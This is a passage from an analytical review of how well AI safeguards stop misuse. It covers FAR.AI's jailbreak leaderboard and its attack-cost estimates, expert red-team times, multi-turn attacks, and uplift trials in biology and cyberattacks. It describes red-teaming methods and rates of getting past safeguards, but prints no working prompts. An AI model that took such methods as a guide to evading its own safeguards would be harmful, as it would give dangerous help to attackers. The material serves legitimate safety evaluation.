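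An attack success rate isn't adjusted this way, so an answer that anyone could get from an open-weight model counts the same as one available nowhere else. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* describes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as on par with Mythos on benchmarks and free of guardrails. If that holds for hacking in practice, Fable 5's cyber filters withhold much less from attackers than they did at launch, but still prevent penetration testers from using Fable 5.

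## FAR.AI's tests of what it costs to get past safeguards

Anthropic designed its tests for its own models, so the results can't show whether someone Claude refuses could get the same help from a competitor. In summer 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards.

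### The same attacks on every model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one red teamer put together another 500 based on experience of what tends to work. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 on each model.

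The tests used 72 requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on eight requests per field. Attacks that worked on at least half of those went on to 24 more, and attacks that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in one or more fields.

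| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood every attack. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

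A language model classified each answer as harmful or not. People checked 600 of its classifications and found that it had counted 2% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 24% of the real successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

The leaderboard doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. This matters for Fable 5, which FAR.AI tested in mid-July, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that avoids this problem by combining how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones.

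### Where the dollar figures come from

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and several of the 63 may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled a thrifty attacker who stops at the first success. This attacker tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests. Roughly,

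cost = price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried

If a request cost 20 cents, an attack needed 20 requests on average, and one attack in 50 worked, the expected cost of a successful attack would be $0.20 × 20 × 50 = $200. The full calculation also gives a higher cost when the successful attacks closely resemble one another.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
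|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), mixes the two methods when it contrasts $58 with more than $14,000, which is about 245 times as much. Using the thrifty attacker's costs for both figures, the $14,200 minimum is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the field. For an attacker who skips the quick first check, it is only 15 to 20 times Grok's cost. The real gap could be larger because $14,200 is a minimum. The choice of method heavily affects the size of the published gap, but not the ranking of the models.

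The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok in every field. The technical report contradicts this, since most of the random jailbreaks were universal in only one field and none was universal in biology. Which field looks weakest also depends on how the cost is calculated. Cyber was Grok's cheapest field by simple average, at $24, but the thrifty attacker would pay more there than in any other field where FAR.AI found a jailbreak.

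All these prices cover only the charge for using the model, not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the risk of a ban. At the rates in the first table, someone would try about 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5, or 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for each universal jailbreak found. At 40 requests per attack, as in FAR.AI's first round, that would be more than 600 requests about weapons or hacking to Grok and more than 2,200 to Gemini. A developer that monitored its accounts would have many chances to notice these requests.

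### What zero in 1,000 proves

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks limits how common they can be. If 0.4% of all the possible combinations worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 and finding none would be

(1 − 0.004)^1000 ≈ 0.02

So the true rate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is very probably below 0.4%. But 0.4% of 100 million combinations is 400,000, so many could still work. The $14,200 figure comes from the same kind of reasoning, so it depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. A larger test that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure.

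The biology result needs more caution because the program that judged the answers missed a third of the successful ones in that field. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses are probably not spread that evenly across attacks. For explosives, the program missed 27% of successes, which would cap scores at 73% if the misses were even, yet some attacks reached 75%. But a few universal jailbreaks for biology may have gone uncounted.

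The limit also applies only to these attacks, which were fixed in advance rather than adapted to a model's replies. Cisco, a networking and security company, tested 15 older models with single requests and with attackers who persisted after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that persistence raised the success rate against Claude models from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%, and against Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 73%. Amazon's models became harder to break when attackers persisted. These are success rates for getting a single harmful answer, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

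FAR.AI does not seem to have published a second full report, although all four companies have since released newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, covers some of them. In its tests of safeguards against biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the chances were 1.4% and 5.7%. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would give an even chance of getting at least one harmful biology answer from GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests are too different from FAR.AI's to show whether either company's safeguards improved, but they show that a model from a company with a perfect result in July can still fail against other attacks.

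### Does random search stand for a novice?

FAR.AI uses random search to represent a low-effort attacker because it requires no judgement about which attacks are promising. But the researchers running the search were far better equipped than a novice. They had gathered the building blocks for the attacks and rewritten them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. They also had a program to recognise useful answers, which a person without training in chemistry may not be able to do. Timm and colleagues accept that, for anyone without their tools, the prices are meaningful only as a comparison.

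Results from a public contest suggest that the ability to get past safeguards varies widely. According to Gray Swan, 4,508 people attacked about two dozen models for prizes in November 2026, and only 1,179 of them (26%) succeeded even once. Yet 2.8% of all messages sent succeeded. If every message had the same chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Either most participants gave up early or a minority were much better than the rest.

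However, a novice can learn a jailbreak from someone else instead of searching for one. The terrorist group Boko Haram trained members of different cells to jailbreak models, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive. Finding a jailbreak may cost $58 or $14,200, but the next person can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it. The cost of random search is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a novice would have to spend.

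Many chatbot users try to get past refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least once a week in mid-2024. About 28% of those who answered the question had tried to get something a chatbot had refused them, and half of that group had tried more than once. They made up two-thirds of everyone who remembered a refusal. Their reasons split about equally between fun, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting particular information. One person, for example, was writing a book with a gory scene.

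The survey didn't establish how many succeeded or how many of the requests were harmful. It does suggest that users often try again after a refusal, which is another reason to distrust block rates for single messages. It also means a developer can't treat every attempt to get round a refusal as a sign of bad intent.

Jailbreak attempts may be simple. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) compared jailbreaks with ordinary chat on 12 measures, such as length, variety of vocabulary and readability. They used 2.2 million conversations from sources including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and records of two hacking contests. The differences were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons and small in the other three. They conclude that users cannot get beyond a low level of sophistication, and that developers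 can keep ahead of them.

However, they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic, so an exchange of insults could qualify but a polite request for a weapon recipe would not. OpenAI's moderation tool, which supplied some of the ratings, missed most of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, so many real jailbreaks were probably in the "ordinary" group. Complexity of wording is also a poor guide to effort, because someone may have spent a week finding a short text that works, and thousands of others may then have pasted it.

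### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its own specialists need to get past safeguards. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, that the institute had got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

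Specialists adapt their attacks as they go, so their times cover a kind of attack that FAR.AI didn't test. Davies found almost no link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributed the gains in resistance to developers' work on safeguards. This fits FAR.AI's finding that four similarly advanced models performed very differently.

A novice would presumably need longer than the institute's specialists, and might never succeed. Some novices would give up well before seven hours. How much the delay reduces risk depends on how many people would keep trying, which neither the institute's times nor FAR.AI's prices measure.

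### How good the answers are

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model's answers worse, as two methods did with Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study cited by Timm and colleagues, found that this loss disappears as models become more capable. A developer therefore can't rely on worse answers to limit misuse when a filter fails, especially with its most capable model.

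FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were correct. Its program looked for specific, relevant and detailed content, and the people who checked the program's results specialized in attacking models, not in weapons. A fluent but wrong answer could therefore count as a success. The counts may overstate how useful some universal jailbreaks are, especially to a novice, although the study by Zhu and colleagues makes this less likely for the most capable models.

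### One weak model among several

People determined to get harmful help can try the model with the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI argues that the security of a whole group of models therefore depends on its weakest members. For example, suppose 1,000 people want the same harmful help, and half start with a model that has strong safeguards and half with one that has weak safeguards. Half of the people blocked by the first model then try the second. Nobody tries a third time, and both models give equally good help.

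| | Strong model blocks | Weak model blocks | People who get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 99% | 50% | 379 |
| Strong model improves | 99.9% | 50% | 375 |
| Weak model improves | 99% | 90% | 80 |

Cutting the strong model's failures by 90% stops four people from getting help, while improving the weak model stops about 300. This difference is the argument for FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of known attacks that every leading model should resist. FAR.AI says developers could meet it with defences that their competitors already use.

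It is less certain how many blocked users switch to another model. FAR.AI considers it unlikely that they would give up, but its tests involved no real users. Switching would be easy for many people. The numbers using ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini in Grosse and Ebert's survey imply that at least 24% of regular users already used more than one of them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and that its uses included designing explosive devices. This doesn't prove that refusals drove the group from one model to another, but a ban by one company would have left it with four others it had already used.

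The argument also depends on the field. Grok and Gemini were easy substitutes in chemistry and hacking, but random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Someone who couldn't get help with biology from Claude would have gained less by switching to one of the other three.

### Open-weight models

That person could also choose an open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field they tested, including biological weapons. Davies estimates that open-weight models in general are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*.

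FAR.AI's researchers themselves used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the harmful requests for the leaderboard. They chose open-weight models to rate those requests because closed models often refused. DeepSeek also wrote the sample answers they used to draw up the marking scheme. The leaderboard therefore measures how well Claude or GPT withholds the kind of information that a freely available model had already supplied, though perhaps less accurately. It can't show how much more a stronger model would have provided.

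Like Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks, a draft from the Frontier Model Forum considers the alternatives available to attackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. As open-weight models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower, even though attackers are no worse off.

But today's substitutes are weaker than the best closed models, at least for hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a joint American and British government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards allow it to help develop attacks. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 in the same set of tests, which is strong evidence against IBM's description of GLM-5.2 as on par with Mythos.

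A blocked user who switches to Kimi K3 gets less help, and this hurts novices most. An experienced hacker may be able to take over at step 17 and finish the job, but someone who relied on the model for every step has access to only part of a network and doesn't know how to continue. In the formula for the reduction in misuse, *d* counts only people who find equal help elsewhere, so it could be low for novices even if nearly all of them switched to an open-weight model. It would rise as those models caught up, even if the closed models' safeguards stayed the same.

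## Trials with novices in biology and cybersecurity

FAR.AI's tests end when a model gives a harmful answer. Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether such answers help anyone. These trials usually assign people at random to do a task with or without AI.

Early trials found little evidence that AI helped people plan attacks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people, who did at most slightly better at planning a biological threat with GPT-4 than with the internet alone. In an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, AI made no significant difference to how workable people's attack plans were. Three trials published in 2026, one in a laboratory and two on computers, used newer models.

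### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the methods involved. The participants worked in a laboratory for four hours each weekday for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

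The tasks followed the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with one that isn't known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

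Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters also expected far more successes than there were. With a success rate of 6.6% without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

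Tasks can also be too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a very small pilot study, points out that if most people can finish without AI, a trial can't detect any help that AI gives.

The individual steps of Active Site's trial are more informative than the final result. In the cell-growing task, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

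AI helped less with assembling DNA, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to notice such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Among AI users, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. In an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers warns that such trials may understate the real-world risk because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well.

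The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, which suits a study of how much the models can help. But switching off classifiers doesn't undo refusal training, so the models may still have refused some of the participants' requests.

### Biology on a computer

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, studied biology tasks that people could do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 people and eight sets of tasks. Ten people from non-science backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long coding task either with or without AI. People had between 90 minutes and 13 hours, depending on the task.

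In the trial, AI raised novices' share of right answers from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The trial's best-known finding, that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI, is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer rose roughly fourfold, from 5:95 to about 17:83. The 95% range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, leaves little doubt that AI helped.

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of these sets. On several sets, the models did better alone than novices using AI did. In a molecular biology test, for instance, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%.

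The gain was much larger than any in Active Site's laboratory trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, since a model can answer a written question outright but can't handle cells for someone. But the two trials also differed in their participants, tasks and time limits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

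### What the 89.6% measures

Scale AI and SecureBio left the models' safeguards on, unlike Active Site. The summary of their paper says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting information with possible harmful uses despite the safeguards. The main text says instead that 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty, which would also count people who said nothing about safeguards.

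The figure comes from notes that participants wrote after each task. The instructions asked AI users, among other things, to describe times when the AI was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but didn't ask about refusals. A language model then labelled the notes, and one label was for people who described struggling with safety filters or refusals. It applied that label to 10.4% of AI users. The other 89.6% includes people who never encountered a safeguard, people who got past one easily and people who didn't think to mention one.

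The labelling also seems unreliable. A separate label, "LLM refusal", went to 24.7% of AI users and 22.1% of the people working without AI, who had no model to refuse them. The published list of labels doesn't define this label. The percentages also don't seem to be based on the number of participants. Those for AI users all fit a total of 77, and those for the comparison group fit 68, although the trial had only 57 participants. The researchers may have counted some people once for each set of tasks.

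RAND's trial of cyberattack exercises found that half of the AI users encountered refusals. The two results could both be right, since they come from different fields and measure different things. A person who encounters a refusal, rewords the question and gets an answer would count in RAND's figure but might never mention the refusal in a note.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 89.6% that current safeguards fail to prevent dangerous use of AI in biology and "hardly even mitigate" it in realistic situations. That follows only if the safeguards were meant to block the tasks in the study. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, objects that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards. It counts only one set, Long-Form Virology, as a plausible test of the safeguards.

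The objection is right about much of the material, such as general questions about laboratory methods and reading scientific figures, but it goes too far. In other sets, people had to solve practical problems in experiments with viruses and other pathogens, and one coding task concerned evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Zhang and colleagues also note that models refused some requests outside Long-Form Virology.

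On the two tasks closest to misuse, AI made no measurable difference. In Long-Form Virology, which involves designing parts of a virus, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. In the task on evading DNA checks, both groups scored zero. These results don't show that safeguards worked. Zhang and colleagues attribute the virology result to giving every participant a key scientific paper, which left less for AI to add.

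Long-Form Virology also provides the clearest evidence that safeguards were active. When the researchers gave its tasks to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of them. Participants had several models in the same tool, so anyone refused by one could ask another. This made displacement about as easy as it could be. If participants got round refusals by switching, their success reflects the permissiveness of the least restrictive model more than the effect of safeguards in general.

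Zhang and colleagues have better evidence for a weaker claim. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus experiments, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. The safeguards let through enough help to raise scores that much. Developers may have meant to allow this help, because virologists ask the same kinds of questions in legitimate work.

The safeguards have also changed since the trial. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stricter protection against biological weapons, became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. The result therefore provides little evidence about the classifiers Anthropic has used since then, including Fable 5's much stricter ones.

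The researchers could get a better figure from data they already have. Their tool recorded almost everything participants asked the models, so they could count the refusals and check whether people reworded the request, switched models or gave up. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) takes this approach with the same requests from student defenders as Campbell's study. It finds that the share refused ranged from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one that its developer had trained with more emphasis on safety.

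### Cyberattack exercises

RAND ran the third trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In it, 157 people tried to break into practice systems, half with AI and half without (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

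The trial had three exercises, each a complete attack with several stages. Almost nobody finished the two harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times as fast with AI. Most of its estimates, including the one for speed, were not statistically significant.

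AI helped novices most with the first questions in each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, refusing early could matter more than refusing later, when novices would have progress they didn't want to lose, though the trial didn't test this.

Half of the AI users had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those (a fifth of all AI users, or about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues describe the effect as a loss of efficiency, so the refusals evidently slowed people down, but it is unclear whether they stopped anyone from finishing an exercise. Comparing people who met refusals with people who didn't wouldn't settle this, because the first group may have asked more direct questions or got far enough to need more dangerous help, and either could affect their results.

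RAND's finding of little uplift was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, which lets Claude run commands on a computer by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when the program got stuck.

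So in the earlier trial, the limit may have been people's ability to use a chatbot's advice. A tool that carries out the attack removes most of that limit, because a novice no longer needs to understand an answer or follow it correctly. A safeguard that slows a person down by three follow-ups also matters less if a single request that gets through can complete the attack. But the exercises had no defenders trying to detect the intruder, so they don't show that a novice could successfully attack a well-protected company.

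### What the trials left out

All three trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't. They didn't measure what safeguards prevent, because none of them compared people who had AI with safeguards to people who had AI without them.

Let *a* be the success rate without AI, *g* the rate with a model that has safeguards, and *u* the rate with the same model after the developer removes them.

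| Difference | What it measures | Trials that estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| *u* − *a* | How much the model could help | Active Site, approximately, because only the classifiers were off |
| *g* − *a* | How much the model still helps despite its safeguards | Scale AI and SecureBio; RAND |
| *u* − *g* | How much help the safeguards prevent | None |

Subtracting the second row from the first does not give a valid figure for the last row, because the trials used different tasks, people and models. For example, subtracting Scale AI's gain of 12 percentage points from Active Site's loss of 1.4 points would imply that safeguards make AI more helpful.

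Active Site's result puts a rough upper limit on what classifiers could have prevented in its laboratory, because if a model without classifiers doesn't help novices, there is no help for classifiers to block. But the limit is loose, because at the top of the trial's 95% range, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and perfect safeguards could have prevented all of that rise.

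No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to use the same model with or without its safeguards and then measured what they could do. The closest work varies safeguards but measures other outcomes. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) measured how 480 people reacted to different styles of refusal. They disliked direct refusals most and partial answers least. These reactions could affect whether someone tries again, but the study didn't measure that.

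In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested AI biology assistants with different filters, using sets of questions instead of human participants. The study measured how much more often each system intervened on risky questions than on similar harmless ones. Two of six combinations of model and filter met the study's standard, and both used Claude Opus. Claude's own refusals produced a gap of 55 percentage points before any filter acted. One of the two filters added nothing to this gap, and the other reduced it by 4 points.

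Anyone who looked only at the final answers would have credited the filters with refusals that came from Claude. Researchers could make the same mistake in a trial with people. If the "unprotected" model lacks classifiers but still has refusal training, the trial measures only what the classifiers add. Mahato also stresses that his results do not show whether anyone would be less able to cause biological harm.

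### A trial with three groups

The missing trial would randomly assign people to work without AI, with a model that has its usual safeguards, or with the same model without them. For example, suppose 5% succeed without AI, 6% with the protected model and 10% with the unprotected one. The model could add 5 percentage points, and the safeguards prevent 4 of them, so they remove

(*u* − *g*) ÷ (*u* − *a*) = (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 5) = 80%

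of the uplift. The group without AI is necessary because a gap of 4 points could otherwise mean that safeguards prevented nearly all the help or only a small part of it.

Success is rare, so such a trial needs a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, using the usual 5% standard of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

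For rates of 5% and 10%, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 432

A slightly more exact formula gives 435 people per group, or 1,305 in all, more than eight times as many as Active Site had. The table uses this formula for the differences in the example.

| Question | Success rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unprotected model help? | 5% and 10% | 435 |
| Do the safeguards prevent some of that help? | 6% and 10% | 721 |
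| Does the protected model still help a little? | 5% and 6% | about 8,200 |

The last row matters to a developer that wants to claim its protected model gives novices no extra help. A small trial would probably find no significant difference between 5% and 6%, but that wouldn't show that the model was safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers set the largest acceptable uplift in advance, then test whether the result is reliably below it.

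They also want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect, since missing one could be worse than a false alarm. That would raise the 435 to 719. Their own proposal also has three groups, but they are people alone, AI alone and people with AI. It would show whether people add anything to what the model can do, and RAND's later test with Claude Code shows that this is worth knowing. It wouldn't measure the effect of safeguards unless researchers also varied those.

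METR's essay puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per person. At that rate, a trial with 1,305 people would cost about $16 million. The real cost would probably be lower because, according to the essay, most costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward once people are taking part. The essay describes the need for skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial full time for over a year.

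Researchers could also choose a more common outcome. They would need only about 200 people per group to detect a gap like the one in Active Site's cell-growing task, 55% against 69%. But a person who can grow cells is still far from producing a virus. Trials on computers are easier to enlarge. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials in fields from biology to education. The researchers' trials had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

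### Safe tasks and realistic refusals

Researchers running uplift trials can't ethically ask people to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. This is a problem for trials of safeguards in particular, because safeguards are supposed to let harmless requests through. If they do, the groups with and without safeguards get the same help, and the safeguards appear useless.

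A developer could avoid this problem by forbidding something harmless in the trial. Anthropic, for instance, could write rules that treat one harmless laboratory procedure as a weapon, train a classifier on them, and measure how much less the protected group achieved. This would test how well that kind of safeguard stops a novice who wants a complete procedure. It wouldn't show whether the real rules cover the right topics, or whether fear of a ban would deter people.

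The trial should also let blocked participants try other models. If the protected group can use only one model and the internet, the trial can't measure displacement to other models. Researchers could let some of that group use an open-weight model as well. In most uplift trials, a participant who secretly uses another model spoils the comparison, but here researchers would want to measure how many people switched after a refusal and whether the other model helped them as much.

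Safeguards can also change during a long trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was planning a study of cyberattacks when the model began to refuse many more requests after an update. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version of the model and its filters available until the trial ends. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through, which made the trial more realistic but its results harder to attribute to any one model.

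Participants also differ from attackers in how much they want to succeed. Most of the people who answered written questions for Scale AI earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. A participant with little to gain might give up after one refusal, which would make safeguards look more effective than they would be against a determined attacker. A large bonus for success would narrow this gap, though it couldn't reproduce an attacker's motives.

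Finally, a trial tests only the route to harm that its designers chose. Another researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Safeguards have the same limitation, since a filter that blocks a laboratory procedure may still allow advice on buying equipment.

### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some biosecurity writers object that trials should focus on experts. Experts know what to ask and can recognise wrong answers, so they may be able to use a model for dangerous work well before novices can. If so, trials with novices would reveal the danger too late. Past attackers also had training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had science degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

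The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, including 200,000 with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale. That makes about 300 potential attackers among the novices and an average of 0.2 among the experts. At that ratio of about 1,500 to one, experts would be the greater danger only if each expert attacker were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each novice.

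That ratio isn't impossible. About 6% of Active Site's participants completed the three core tasks, so on those tasks an expert could be at most 17 times as likely to succeed. But the trial provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to get everything right, from buying the equipment to releasing the virus, and a novice's chance of doing that could be close to zero. If so, even a large number of novices would add little to the risk. The reply also assumes that experts are no more likely than other people to want to attack, and nobody knows whether that is true.

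The trials don't show whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In RAND's easiest exercise, novices gained more than technical participants, but almost nobody in either group succeeded at the harder ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that experts will gain speed, breadth and help with problems more than basic skills they lack. A little help could therefore be enough for an expert who is missing one piece of knowledge to succeed, but would leave a novice far from the goal.

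Novices are still a sensible group for a first trial of safeguards, because they are the people safeguards are most likely to stop. If a model with safeguards helped novices as much as one without, it would be hard to argue that the safeguards would stop experts. But a good result with novices wouldn't show that the safeguards also work against experts, who can describe dangerous work as ordinary research, often truthfully, and divide it into parts that look harmless. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, working scientists continued their project after the filter had blocked them.

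Trials with experts are harder to run. According to METR's essay, experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the work is new. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do, so two small groups could be unequal before the trial began. To deal with this, researchers could compare each expert's performance on one task with the protected model and a similar task with the unprotected one, with half the experts starting with each model. This design would need fewer people, but experts who started with the unprotected model could use what they learned from it on the second task.

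## Two estimates of how much risk safeguards remove

The uplift trials left out the comparison that would show what safeguards prevent. Two groups of researchers have used other methods to estimate what safeguards prevent at the last stage, when someone causes harm. One devised formulas that convert red-team results into expected damage. The other asked experts how likely a human-caused epidemic would be with and without protective measures.

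### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that safeguards keep the risk from its AI assistant below a chosen threshold. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the work, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the work as one of several possible paths. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so it has no results for a real model.

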